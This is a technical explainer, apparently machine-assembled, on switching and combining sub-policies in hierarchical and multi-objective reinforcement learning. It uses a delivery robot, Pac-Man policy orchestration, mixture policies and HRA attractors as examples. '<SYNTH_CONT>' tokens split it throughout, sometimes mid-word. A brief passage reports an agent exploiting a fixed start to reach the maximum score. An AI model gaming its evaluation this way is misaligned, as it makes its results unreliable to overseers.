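| Interruption | A comparison of values at each step | 0.1 s |

Suppose the robot is driving at one metre per second under Deliver, and a person steps out two metres ahead just after the controller has committed to 16 steps. Deliver still reads the sensors ten times a second, but it was never rewarded for keeping clear. The robot comes within a metre of the person after one second. The controller can't call Keep-clear until 1.6 seconds have passed, when the gap is 0.4 metres. If the controller could choose again at every step, it could react with 1.9 metres left.

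A fixed length at least lets the designer calculate this delay beforehand, but the right length is hard to pick. In Henaff and colleagues' small tasks, fixed lengths that were too short or too long both reduced the score, and letting the controller choose the length did about as well as the best fixed one. The controller learned to give fighting the full 128 steps less often than healing, perhaps because fighting for too long can kill the agent while healing for too long only wastes time. But it still chooses the length in advance, without information about what will happen during those steps.

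Learned termination can respond to events, but its timing is harder to bound. At ten steps per second, an option that stops with probability 0.05 at each step lasts two seconds on average, but about one run in twenty lasts more than six seconds. A designer can prevent such long runs by setting a maximum length.

### Interrupting an option

Interruption lets the controller abandon an option before it would normally stop. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues describe a practical setting in which a robot already has controllers for various subtasks, perhaps written by hand, and someone must decide how to switch among them.

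In their 1999 paper on options, Sutton and colleagues proved that interruption can improve an existing agent without any retraining. Take any MDP, any set of options and a controller that picks options according to the current state. Let Q(s, o) and V(s) be the values when every option runs to its end. Now let an option also stop in states where

Q(s, o) < V(s),

that is, where carrying on is worth less than a fresh choice. The new agent's expected return is at least as high from every state, and strictly higher from any state that can lead to an interruption. The reason is simple. At each interruption, the agent exchanges something worth Q(s, o) for something worth more, and it can gain again at later interruptions.

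For example, if people fill the corridor while Deliver is running, continuing might have a value of 4.0 and choosing again a value of 5.5. The controller should then interrupt Deliver.

The theorem assumes that the values are correct for the existing controller, but learned estimates may not be. The agent doesn't have to interrupt everywhere the inequality holds, so a designer can allow interruptions only where the estimated gain is well above the likely error. Q and V must also measure what the designer wants to improve. If they measure deliveries alone, interruption will produce more deliveries but may reduce clearance. Like the guarantee for options that run to their end, the theorem covers only the average return. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* extends the method from discounted returns to average reward per step, which suits a robot that works around the clock.

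### What running options to the end costs

Interruption changes how the agent uses a controller that learned with uninterrupted options. A controller that learns from the outset to expect a fresh choice at every step might do better still. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two gains. In a small grid world where each step costs one point and some moves have random results, they calculated the expected return for each combination:

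| The controller's training assumes | Options run to the end | Fresh choice every step |
|---|---|---|
| Options run to the end | −12 | −11 |
| Fresh choice every step | −14 | −8 |

Choosing a sub-policy again at every step saves one point with the original controller, and retraining the controller saves three more. The result is worst when a controller trained to correct its choices cannot do so.

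Liu and Jing prove that this ordering, allowing for ties, holds for every two-level hierarchy with fixed sub-policies if rewards are bounded, the task has at least some minimum chance of ending at each step, and each controller is optimal for the way it was trained. The result applies to the delivery robot's design, which has two levels. In deeper hierarchies, new choices by the top level can make performance worse because the levels below may pursue different rewards. The proof covers optimal controllers, so experiments are needed to find out whether a partly trained one benefits.

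They tested this with option-critic in the four-room grid, adding two kinds of randomness. In the "slip" version, a move sometimes ended in a random neighbouring cell. In the "teleport" version, it could also land the agent anywhere in the grid. These are the average numbers of steps to the goal when the random event had a probability of one third:

| Test | Options run to the end | Same policies, fresh choice every step | Trained for fresh choices |
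|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleport, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Teleport, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

The results varied a lot between training runs. For example, the 41.8 in the first row has a standard deviation of 35.1. But both changes lowered the average in all twelve settings that Liu and Jing tried, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing, at least in this grid. Evidence from other tasks is more mixed. Fresh choices raised the success rate from 49% to 72% on one simulated robot task, but by only two or three percentage points on three others. On a simulated running task, a second stage of training with fresh choices raised the average return by 0.5% with two options and 7.4% with eight, well within the spread across runs.

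Fresh choices at every step from the start of training worked less well. Running an option for a while takes the agent to places that it would seldom reach by switching constantly. If the controller interrupts an option that is still learning, the experience that follows also belongs to a different option. The method in the table's last column therefore gathers experience with options that run to their end, but updates the controller as if it could choose again after one step:

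Q(s, o) ← r + γ max Q(s′, o′), taking the maximum over all options o′.

Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They train on segments of fixed length, partly to keep the options from degenerating, but in use they let the high-level policy pick a new option at every step. So a designer doesn't have to accept a 1.6-second delay in the corridor because 16-step options worked best in training.

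### Handing over to the next sub-policy

More frequent switching also creates more chances for a sub-policy to start in a state where it has never trained. Suppose the designer trained Save-charge alone, always starting it in an open corridor with no parcel aboard. Deliver then stops in the lift with a parcel aboard and the doors closing. Save-charge will still output a movement, but neither its training nor its tests give any reason to trust that movement. An initiation set can rule out such a start, but many methods don't use one. Matthews and colleagues, for example, let every option start in any state.

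Henaff and colleagues note that training skills separately and adding a controller afterwards has worked well on real and simulated robots. But this approach requires varied starting states, and sometimes an agent can reach the right ones only by mastering other skills first, as when a robot must learn to enter a lift before it can practise leaving it.

A designer can record where Deliver stops and begin some of Save-charge's training episodes there. Joint training, as in SOL, does this automatically, because each option starts wherever the previous one left the agent. But the parts are then no longer independent. If someone retrains Deliver, it may stop in places that earlier tests of Save-charge didn't cover. Liu and Jing warn of a similar effect when the controller improves after the sub-policies have finished training. They add that sub-policies the controller rarely calls may get too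 little training. Save-charge might run only twice a day, but a failure could leave the robot stranded in front of a lift.

Small gaps in coverage add up. If 95% of hand-offs land in states covered by the next sub-policy's training, and a trip has ten independent hand-offs, all ten land in covered states on about 60% of trips. With thirty hand-offs, the figure falls to 21%. Options that end in predictable places, as in *The Termination Critic*, reduce the number of starting states that training has to cover. Interruption increases that number, since an option can then stop almost anywhere. The designer can limit the increase by allowing interruptions only in states similar to those the next sub-policy has trained from. Written entry and exit conditions let the designer check this before the robot runs.

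## Running one sub-policy at a time: by rule, by learned choice or by lot

When the controller runs one sub-policy at a time, every action comes from exactly one sub-policy. The designer can write a rule for choosing the sub-policy, have the agent learn the choice, or have the controller choose at random.

### A fixed rule

For the delivery robot, a rule might have three lines, which the controller checks from the top:

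| Situation | Active sub-policy |
|---|---|
| A person is within 2 metres | Keep-clear |
| Nobody is within 2 metres and the charge is below 15% | Save-charge |
| Anything else | Deliver |

A reviewer can read the rule's lines and confirm that they cover every situation and never overlap. Suppose the robot has a parcel aboard, a tenth of its charge left and people in front of the lift. Save-charge controls the robot until it comes within 2 metres of someone, and then Keep-clear takes over. Anyone can work this out before the robot is built. However, the rule doesn't limit what Keep-clear does once it is active, and the first line doesn't trigger if the sensors miss a person.

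Rules like this tend to fail at their boundaries. Suppose someone is standing beside the dock while the battery is low. Save-charge drives the robot towards the dock, Keep-clear takes over at 2 metres and backs it away, and just beyond 2 metres Save-charge takes over again. The robot can repeat this until the battery is flat. Both sub-policies are working as trained, and the log correctly records which one is active at every step.

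The battery limit has a similar problem, because a robot that leaves the dock as soon as it reaches 15% will be back within minutes. Designers usually fix this with two thresholds, so that charging starts below 15% and ends above 80%. Between the two, the active sub-policy depends on what the robot was doing before, so the log has to include that too. Two thresholds don't help with the person at the dock, because they only make each swing longer. The designer needs another line for that case, such as waiting at a distance and calling for help. Each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations to check. A person can check the 8 combinations of three conditions by hand, but checking the 1,024 combinations of ten conditions takes a program.

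People also usually tailor hand-written rules to particular conditions, and the rules become inefficient when those conditions change, as *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning* (Mignacco, Jonckheere and Stoltz, 2025) points out. A 2-metre limit may work well in a quiet corridor but leave the robot in Keep-clear throughout lunchtime. This is the main reason to let the agent learn the choice instead.

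### Two policies for Pac-Man

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) built a learned selector for Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating either of two special dots, called capsules, makes the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, during which the player can eat them. The player earns 10 points for a dot, 200 for a ghost and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches them and 1 for every step.

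The researchers added a rule against eating ghosts, even though the game rewards it. The agent had to infer this rule from recorded games in which the player avoided eating ghosts.

The agent has two sub-policies, a reward policy and a constrained policy. The reward policy learned from the game's own score. For the constrained policy, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. They assumed that this reward was a weighted sum of four quantities: dots eaten, games won, ghosts eaten and games lost. They estimated the weights from 100 recorded games. Scaled to the size of the game's own rewards, the weights are roughly 3 for a dot, 53 for a win, −930 for a ghost and −225 for a loss. The constrained policy then learned from these rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.

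Each policy played 100 games by itself:

| Policy | Average score | Upper bound on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward policy | 1675.86 | 2,170 |
| Constrained policy | 1268.52 | 1,370 if it eats no ghosts |

The constrained policy ate only 0.03 ghosts per game on average, but a policy that learns a rule from examples can still break it occasionally.

### How the selector learns

The controller, which the researchers call the orchestrator, is a contextual bandit. This is a learner that sees a description of the situation, picks one of several options and then sees the reward for that option only. Here the options are the two policies, and the bandit picks again at every step. Its description of the situation, or context, contains only the distance to the nearest scared ghost and a constant. For each policy k, it learns two numbers, aₖ and bₖ, and predicts

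reward = aₖ + bₖ × distance.

The bandit uses Thompson sampling to decide which policy to try. It keeps a bell-shaped distribution of plausible values for aₖ and bₖ, draws one set of values for each policy, and picks the policy with the higher prediction. The distributions are wide at first, so both policies get tried, and they narrow as the bandit gathers evidence.

After each step, the bandit receives the reward

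r = λ(r_C + γV_C(s′)) + (1 − λ)(r_R + γV_R(s′)).

Here r_C is the step's reward under the inferred weights, and r_R is its reward in the game. V_C(s′) and V_R(s′) are the values of the next state for the constrained policy and the reward policy. The user sets λ between 0 and 1. The orchestrator always plays the reward policy at λ = 0, where only the game's reward counts, and the constrained policy at λ = 1.

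The value terms are needed because a bandit learns only from the reward for its latest choice. A step towards a scared ghost brings no immediate reward, even if it leads to 200 points shortly afterwards. But V_C is estimated as if the constrained policy will keep control from the next step on, and V_R as if the reward policy will. At most one of these can happen, and neither does if the orchestrator switches between the policies. So r works as a training signal but doesn't predict the combined agent's future reward.

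### The tipping point

Noothigattu and colleagues trained the orchestrator for 100 games at each of a range of values of the weight λ, then tested it on 100 more. The agent ate many ghosts at values up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22, so an increase of 0.005 was enough to change it from eating as many ghosts as it could to nearly always keeping the rule against eating them.

A rough calculation helps to explain this. Without the value terms, eating a ghost changes the bandit's reward by about

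200(1 − λ) − 930λ,

which is positive when λ is below 0.18 and negative above it. The value terms probably account for the gap between 0.18 and the observed tipping point. Every scared ghost presents almost the same trade-off, so the agent's decisions all flip at about the same λ. The robot with two wings to serve behaves similarly under a weighted sum, jumping from one wing to the other with no compromise in between.

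*Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), a shorter account of the same study, describes what the orchestrator learned at moderate values of λ above the tipping point. The orchestrator starts the game with the reward policy, switches to the constrained policy when Pac-Man eats a capsule, and switches back when the ghosts are no longer scared. This makes sense because the agent can break the rule only while a ghost is scared, so it can play for points the rest of the time.

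A designer could have written this pattern as a two-line rule. The learned choice is also unusually easy to inspect, because it depends on four numbers, two for each policy, from which an engineer can calculate the distance at which the preferred policy changes. A neural network that chose from camera images could label every step just as clearly, but nobody could work out its rule this way.

The log labels every step with the active policy, but this doesn't make the agent predictable. An auditor can look up which policy was active when the agent ate a ghost, but the log doesn't show whether a slightly different λ would have taken the agent past the tipping point and changed its behaviour completely. The delivery robot's operator might lower the weight on clearance a little, expecting slightly faster deliveries. If the setting was close to a tipping point, the robot might start driving straight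 through groups of people.

The designer can look for such tipping points by testing the agent over the whole range of weights, with closer spacing wherever the behaviour jumps, and can then choose a setting well away from any jump. Retraining a policy or changing a unit can move the tipping point, so the designer must repeat the test after either change. In the rough calculation above, doubling the constraint rewards moves the tipping point from about 0.18 to about 0.10.

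The label for one step also doesn't show how the situation arose. In Pac-Man, the reward policy eats the capsule, and the constrained policy then has to deal with the scared ghosts. Similarly, Deliver might drive the robot into a crowded lobby, where Keep-clear takes over and the robot brushes against someone. The log entry at the moment of contact would be Keep-clear, so an auditor would have to look further back to find Deliver's decision to enter the lobby.

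The study demonstrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence about other tasks. It covers one game and one rule. The researchers generated the recorded games with a policy trained with a 1,000-point penalty for eating ghosts, rather than collecting them from people, and added 3% random moves to imitate human error. Real demonstrators would probably disagree about the rule, as Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge. The four quantities also already included ghosts eaten. Inverse reinforcement learning could not have penalised eating ghosts directly if nobody had listed it.

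The researchers kept the context small to show the switching behaviour, so the study provides little evidence about selectors that use richer descriptions. They combined policies, rather than rewards or demonstrations, because the records would be clearer. They don't report scores for the alternatives, so we don't know whether combining policies performs worse.

### What a regret bound compares

Mignacco and colleagues study a learned selector with a mathematical guarantee. Their main example is organ exchange, where donors and recipients arrive over time and a program must decide whom to match now and whom to keep waiting. The sub-policies, which they call experts, are simple rules. One matches from the longest queue, and another makes the match with the highest payoff. A third also picks the highest payoff but ignores some less urgent groups, so that an organ may go to a more urgent patient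 later. A fourth picks a possible match at random.

For each state s, the controller holds a probability q(k | s) of using expert k. At every step, it draws an expert with these probabilities and takes that expert's action. It learns from the advantage of each expert,

A(s, k) = Q(s, k) − V(s),

which measures how much better it would be to use expert k once in this state than to draw an expert as usual. In one version, the probability of an expert is proportional to exp(η × the sum of its past advantages in that state), where η sets the speed of learning. With η = 1, an expert whose advantages add up to 2 is 7.4 times as likely to act as one whose advantages add up to 0.

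The guarantee concerns regret, the total amount by which the controller falls short of a benchmark over T rounds of learning:

regret = Σ (V* − Vₜ), summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

Vₜ is the value of the controller's choices in round t, and V* is the value of the best state-dependent mixture of the given experts, where q(k | s) is the probability of choosing expert k in state s. This benchmark is at least as good as any single expert, because "always use expert k" is one of the mixtures. But it can be much worse than the best policy for the task. A controller with zero regret could still get stuck in a blocked doorway if none of its sub-policies ever backs out of one.

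On average over the rounds, Mignacco and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall is at most

ε/(1 − γ) + B/((1 − γ)²T).

In the first term, ε is the bias in the estimated advantages, so this term shrinks only if the estimates improve. In the second, B grows roughly with √(T ln K) for K experts, so the term shrinks as T increases. The researchers show that the bias falls towards zero when the program keeps a separate estimate for each state, but the neural networks they use for larger problems add their own errors.

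The bound is loose for tasks where distant rewards matter. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 100. For three experts, the second term alone stays above 100 for about the first 11,000 rounds, so the bound is uninformative during that time. The term falls to 1 after about 110 million rounds. Mignacco and colleagues report that in simulations their method learned faster and performed better than the individual experts and standard reinforcement learning. These results are probably a better guide to learning speed than the bound.

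The theorem uses a single reward, so someone has to combine the objectives beforehand. It also bounds only the loss of average return, so a designer who wants to stop the controller from choosing an expert in certain states has to add separate safety rules.

After training, this controller doesn't need to choose experts at random. Choosing among experts is itself an MDP whose actions are the experts, and an MDP with a single reward always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices. The designer can therefore make the controller always pick the most probable expert in each state, and test it as an ordinary rule. This fixed version needs new tests, since it may behave differently from the random one if learning stopped early.

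### Mixture policies

With several objectives, random choice among policies can be worth keeping after training. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) distinguishes agents that draw one policy for a whole episode, agents that draw a new one every step or every few steps, and agents that combine several policies' actions. The controller for organ exchange draws at every step. A mixture policy, as the term is used here, draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

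If the agent draws policy i with probability pᵢ, the expected return is the weighted average of the policies' own expected returns:

V = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ.

This holds for each objective separately, because every episode is an ordinary run of one of the policies. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives the same formula for problems in which the agent observes only part of the state. It also defines the degree of a mixture as the smallest number of deterministic policies that can make it up, so a tester knows how many policies to examine.

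Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a mixture beats a deterministic policy on both objectives. A trading ship carries goods to another planet and returns with the payment. It can take one of three routes in each direction:

| Route | Outward journey | Return journey |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Always succeeds, takes 12 | Always succeeds, takes 10 |
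| Direct | Succeeds 90% of the time, takes 6 | Succeeds 90% of the time, takes 8 |
| Teleport | Succeeds 85% of the time, takes 0 | Succeeds 85% of the time, takes 0 |

A failure ends the mission. On the direct route, pirates stop the ship after 1 unit of time on the way out or 7 on the way back. The owner wants more than 88% of missions to succeed and, subject to that, wants them to take as little time as possible.

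There are nine deterministic policies, one for each pair of routes. The best for this aim is to go out directly and return indirectly, which has a mean return of (0.9, −14.5), with the success rate first and the time as a negative number. Now suppose the ship draws lots before each mission. With probability 0.65 it teleports out and returns indirectly, which has a mean return of (0.85, −8.5). With probability 0.35 it takes the indirect route both ways, which has a mean return of (1, −22). The mixture's mean return is

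0.65 × (0.85, −8.5) + 0.35 × (1, −22) = (0.9025, −13.225).

The mixture is better than the deterministic policy on both objectives. It raises the chance of success by only a quarter of a percentage point, but cuts the average time by about 9%. The exact probabilities aren't critical, because the mixture is better on both objectives whenever the ship teleports out with a probability between about 0.56 and 0.67.

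Roijers and colleagues advise mixing only neighbouring policies on the outer edge of the achievable returns. Teleporting both ways, for example, has a mean return of (0.7225, 0). If the ship mixes that policy with the indirect route both ways and keeps the same success rate of 0.9025, the average time rises from 13.2 to about 14.3, because the mixture skips the policy between these two extremes.

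A mixture draws at random between complete policies, whose overall returns the designer can measure beforehand. It therefore also avoids a mistake that a controller can make when it checks a threshold one decision at a time. Vamplew and colleagues consider a learner that applies the 88% threshold separately on each planet. For the return journey, it chooses the direct route, which passes with 90% and is faster than the indirect one. To keep the complete mission above 88%, it must then take the indirect route out, which gives (0.9, −19.9). Going out directly and returning indirectly succeeds just as often and takes 5.4 units less time.

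### What happens in a single episode

The mixture's average of 13.2 is not a duration that any mission can have. These are the possible outcomes:

| Choice | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Success in 10 units of time | 55.25% |
| Mixture | Success in 22 | 35% |
| Mixture | Failure at once | 9.75% |
| Direct out, indirect back | Success in 16 | 90% |
| Direct out, indirect back | Failure after 1 | 10% |

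Suppose a customer needs the ship back within 20 units of time. The deterministic policy meets this deadline on 90% of missions and the mixture on only 55%, even though the mixture has the better average on both objectives. The mixture's risk also varies between missions. If the draw selects teleportation, the mission has a 15% chance of failing, which is higher than under the deterministic policy and above the 12% the owner will accept.

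This is a problem if the owner's demand applies to every episode rather than to the average. If every mission has to succeed, the ship must take the indirect route both ways and accept the 22 units of time. An owner who cares only about the average still needs many runs, because, as Rădulescu and colleagues note, a mixture reaches its intended average only over a large number of them. For example, a ship that flies three missions has about a 27% chance of drawing teleportation for all of them.

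### Drawing once or at every step

If the agent draws a policy again at every step, even with the same probabilities, the weighted average of the policies' returns no longer gives the agent's return, because the agent can combine parts of different policies within one episode.

Suppose the ship chooses with equal probability between taking the indirect route both ways and teleporting both ways. If it draws once per mission, its mean return is (0.86125, −11), halfway between those of the two policies. If it draws again before the return journey, its mean return is similar, at about (0.856, −10.6), but half of the missions use one route out and the other back. Taking the indirect route out and teleporting back has a mean return of (0.85, −12). Teleporting out and returning indirectly succeeds just as often and takes 3.5 units less on average. A designer who tested only the two original policies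 would not have tested either combination.

The difference can be very large when there are more steps. The robot that tosses a coin each morning to decide which wing to serve makes its ten deliveries whichever wing it gets. Suppose it starts midway between the wings and tosses the coin ten times a second instead, with the same probabilities and the same two policies. It would mostly undo its own movements. At one metre per second, it would typically be only about 8 metres from its starting point after ten minutes, and it would deliver almost nothing.

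Drawing one policy at random for each episode makes the robot's behaviour much easier to predict than switching policies within an episode. Any limit that holds in every episode of each policy also holds for the mixture, because each episode runs only one of them. No policy has to take over mid-episode from wherever another has left the robot. If the controller does switch within an episode, the same limits may not hold. For example, if Deliver takes at most five minutes to reach a door and Save-charge takes at most five minutes to reach the dock, a robot that keeps switching between them may reach neither.

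A controller that draws only once can't respond to later events. Noothigattu and colleagues mention an earlier selector, by Laroche and Féraud, that learned which policy to use for the next episode but took no account of the state. In Pac-Man, such a selector would have had to use one policy for the whole game, so it could not have switched to the constrained policy when the ghosts became scared.

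### Random choice in deployment

The argument for randomisation is that it can reach compromises that no deterministic policy offers. Siddique and colleagues argue that searching only deterministic policies is therefore not enough for fairness rules like theirs. Under the rule that puts a weight of 0.7 on the worse-served wing, the average return of the daily coin toss scores 5, against 4 for the deterministic policy that serves both wings. But each day of the coin toss scores only 3, so someone who applies the rule to each day would prefer the deterministic policy.

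Choosing at random may also be wrong in some cases, whatever the average results. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a policy that determines a patient's treatment, where flipping a coin may be inappropriate. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a deterministic policy may be preferable in many problems because its results are more consistent. Kanazawa and Gupta object that random policies are hard to quality-check. They allow random actions during training to help the agent explore, but switch to deterministic ones for evaluation.

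The objection about quality checks is much weaker for a mixture of a few deterministic policies than for an agent that chooses randomly at every step. A tester can examine each policy separately, and anyone who knows the result of the draw knows which policy will run for the rest of the episode. The objection about individual episodes remains. A reasonable test is whether each policy in the mixture would be acceptable if it were drawn for a given episode. If the 88% threshold applies to every mission, teleporting out fails this test however the probabilities are set.

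A designer who wants the same average without a random draw can often use a rota. The ship could teleport out on 13 of every 20 missions and take the indirect route both ways on the other 7, which gives the same proportions as the draw. The robot could serve the north wing on odd days and the south wing on even days. Anyone can look up in advance which policy will run. A rota is less suitable if people can exploit it, for example by sending all their parcels on the favourable days. It also doesn't help someone in the south wing who needs medicine on a north-wing day.

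### Records for a draw

For a mixture policy, the log needs one entry per episode that records which policy was drawn, its version, the probabilities used and the random number that decided the draw. The program should write this entry before the episode starts. An auditor can then repeat the draw from the random number and rerun the drawn policy on the recorded states.

The log also has to include cancelled draws. Suppose an operator dislikes the slow indirect missions and redraws once whenever one comes up. The probability of an indirect mission falls from 35% to about 12%, and the success rate falls to 86.8%, below the owner's threshold. Every mission flown is still labelled correctly, but the redraws would eventually be detectable from the proportions. Over 200 missions without redraws, teleportation should be selected about 130 times, and the count will lie between 117 and 143 in roughly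 95% of cases. With redraws, the expected count is about 175. Over ten missions, the difference would be much harder to detect.

A controller that chooses at every step needs a longer log. Each entry for the Pac-Man orchestrator needs to record the distance, the value of λ, the sampled numbers, the two predictions and the policy it picked. At ten decisions a second, the delivery robot would produce 288,000 entries in an eight-hour day. An auditor can recalculate each choice from its entry, but needs the test results across different values of λ to judge how close the robot was to a tipping point.

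## Adding up the sub-policies' value estimates

Instead of handing control to one sub-policy at a time, a controller can use all of them at every step. Each sub-policy supplies a Q-value for every available action, and the controller takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a).

Take the delivery robot with a parcel aboard, little charge and a group of people in front of the lift. Suppose all the weights are 1 and the Q-values are these:

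| Movement | Deliver | Keep-clear | Save-charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the group | 9 | −8 | −2 | −1 |
| Around the group | 7 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| Back to the dock | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The robot goes around the group, although no sub-policy gives that movement its highest Q-value. If the robot instead took a majority vote, with each sub-policy voting for its highest-valued movement, it would return to the dock with the parcel still aboard. Voting discards information that the Q-values include about how much each sub-policy would lose under the alternatives.

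### From Q-decomposition to Ms. Pac-Man

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, described an agent made of subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process, and an arbitrator that adds up their Q-values. The whole agent reached an optimal policy when the subagents used Sarsa, an algorithm that learns the value of the actions the agent actually goes on to take. It did not when they used Q-learning, in which each subagent learns the value of its own best later actions.

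In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) used the same sum to make a hard task easier to learn. Their architecture (HRA) splits the reward of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man so that every pellet, fruit and ghost has its own reward function. The full game has about 10⁷⁷ states, but the value of reaching one spot in the maze depends only on the player's position and direction, which gives about a thousand states. HRA learned nearly 1,800 of these small value functions, multiplied each by the points for whatever object was at that spot, and added up the results.

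| Player | Score from a fixed start | Score from random starts |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning method | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with similar inputs | 2,423 | 589 |

A3C, a standard deep learning method, trained on about five times as many frames as HRA. But the researchers had built more knowledge into HRA by splitting the reward by object, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adding up values. A smaller fruit-collecting task comes closer to isolating it. Van Seijen and colleagues used the same network for HRA and a standard deep Q-network (DQN) on that task, and HRA did clearly better. When they removed the inputs irrelevant to each fruit, HRA improved further and the DQN got worse.

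The Ms. Pac-Man work also exposed a problem with scale. An early version of HRA reached about 10,000 points and then got worse with further training. When only a few pellets remained, the large negative values for ghosts outweighed the small positive values for pellets, and the agent stopped finishing levels. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the total of all the point-scoring parts to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost penalty to match. The weight of a pellet relative to a ghost then changes as the maze empties, so an auditor would need the scaling factor for each step as well as the Q-values.

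In another experiment, van Seijen and colleagues added a part that memorised the agent's actions when it completed a level without losing a life. This part gave the next memorised action such a high value that the action always had the highest total. With this addition, the agent exploited the fixed start and reached the maximum score of 999,990. One of the delivery robot's sub-policies could take control in the same way if its value estimates were large enough.

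### Why the agent may wait for ever

In its basic form, HRA trains each part by the rule

Qⱼ(s, a) = E[rⱼ + γ max Qⱼ(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′ and uses only part j's own values. Each part's values are therefore correct only if that part keeps control. When the controller adds Deliver's and Save-charge's values for waiting one step, the total includes both the trip to the door and the trip to the dock, although the robot can't begin both at once. In general,

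Σ wⱼ max Qⱼ(s′, a′) ≥ max Σ wⱼQⱼ(s′, a′).

The left side uses the best next action for each part separately, while the right side uses one action for all of them. The two sides are equal only when some action is best for every part, so the sum overestimates most where the parts disagree.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show the consequence with a very small example. An agent can reach goal 1, reach goal 2 or wait, and reaching either goal ends the episode. Suppose each goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9:

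| Action | Part for goal 1 | Part for goal 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reach goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each part's value for waiting is 0.9 because that part could collect its reward one step later. The agent therefore waits, and since nothing has changed at the next step, it keeps waiting and never earns any reward.

The agent waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is larger than both r₁ and r₂. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 3 and 1, waiting scores 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and going to the better goal scores 3, so the agent waits. With rewards of 10 and 1, waiting scores 9.9 and going to goal 1 scores 10, so the agent goes to goal 1. The cause is different from that in the old puzzle of the donkey that starves between food and water because it can't choose. The agent can wait even when one goal is worth more than the other, so breaking ties at random wouldn't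 help.

### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues call a state x an attractor when

max Σ wⱼQⱼ(x, a) < γ Σ wⱼ max Qⱼ(x, a),

with both maxima over the actions a. The left side is the highest total for any action other than waiting. The right side is the total for waiting one step. They prove that a state is an attractor exactly when an agent trained this way would choose to stay there if it could.

Their next example comes from Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. The player stands against a wall to the south, with one fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions. Bumping into the wall leaves the player in place and costs nothing. The totals are:

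- South, into the wall: 3γ²
- North, east or west: γ + 2γ³

Moving towards one fruit takes the player one step closer to it and one step further from the other two. At γ = 0.9, the values add up to 2.43 for bumping into the wall and about 2.36 for moving, so the player bumps into the wall forever. The same happens at any γ between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.4, the totals are 0.48 for bumping into the wall and about 0.53 for moving, so the player moves.

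The distance to the fruits doesn't matter as long as it is the same for all three, because it multiplies both totals by the same factor. So if the delivery robot carried three parcels, with a separate sub-policy for each, it could stop at a T-junction with the three doors equally far away. It wouldn't stop with two parcels for opposite ends of a corridor, because moving would be worth 1 + γ² and waiting 2γ, up to a common factor, and the first is always larger when γ is below 1. The agent in the two-goal example did get stuck, because reaching one goal ended the episode and made the other worthless.

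An agent can also get stuck while it keeps moving. Laroche and colleagues describe a player in a two-by-two square with eight fruits around the edge. At γ = 0.9, moving to another cell of the square scores about 6.5 and eating an adjacent fruit scores about 6.2. The next cell offers the same choice, so the player keeps circling without eating. A monitor that only checks whether the agent has stopped would not detect this.

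### When attractors cannot occur

Laroche and colleagues prove that a state is not an attractor if

γ ≤ 1 / (number of actions − 1).

The theorem assumes that every action has a deterministic result, that one further action can undo it, and that no reward is negative. The proof groups the sub-policies by the action each prefers. Let G be the total value of the largest group and O the total value of all the other groups.

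1. If the agent takes the largest group's action, the total is at least G + γ²O, because the other parts can undo the move and lose at most two steps.
2. If the agent waits, the total is γ(G + O).
3. The first total is at least as large as the second whenever G ≥ γO.
4. No other group is larger than G, so O is at most (number of actions − 1) × G, and the limit on γ follows.

With four actions, γ can be at most one third. At that limit, a reward five steps away keeps 0.4% of its value, and the delivery robot takes five steps in half a second. In Pac-Boy, the limit rises to a half in practice, because the player has to use one of its four actions to stay in place. That agrees with the three-fruit example. The theorem doesn't cover the delivery robot, because Keep-clear and Save-charge learn from penalties.

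Another of their theorems, which places no limit on γ, shows that attractors cannot occur if, for every part, no action is ever worse than losing one turn. This can hold in scheduling, where each part tracks one job's progress and working on another job only delays it. It fails in navigation, because driving away from a door is worse than standing still. Even without attractors, the agent may be far from optimal. The theorems ensure only that it keeps making progress on some goal while it can.

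### Making the values describe the same future

The sum goes wrong because the values in it describe different futures. One repair is to have every part evaluate the policy that the controller really follows:

Qⱼ(s, a) ← rⱼ + γQⱼ(s′, a*),

where a* is the action with the highest total in s′. Suppose that, after waiting, the controller would go to goal 1. Waiting is then worth 0.9 to the first part and 0 to the second, so it scores 0.9, and the agent goes to a goal at once.

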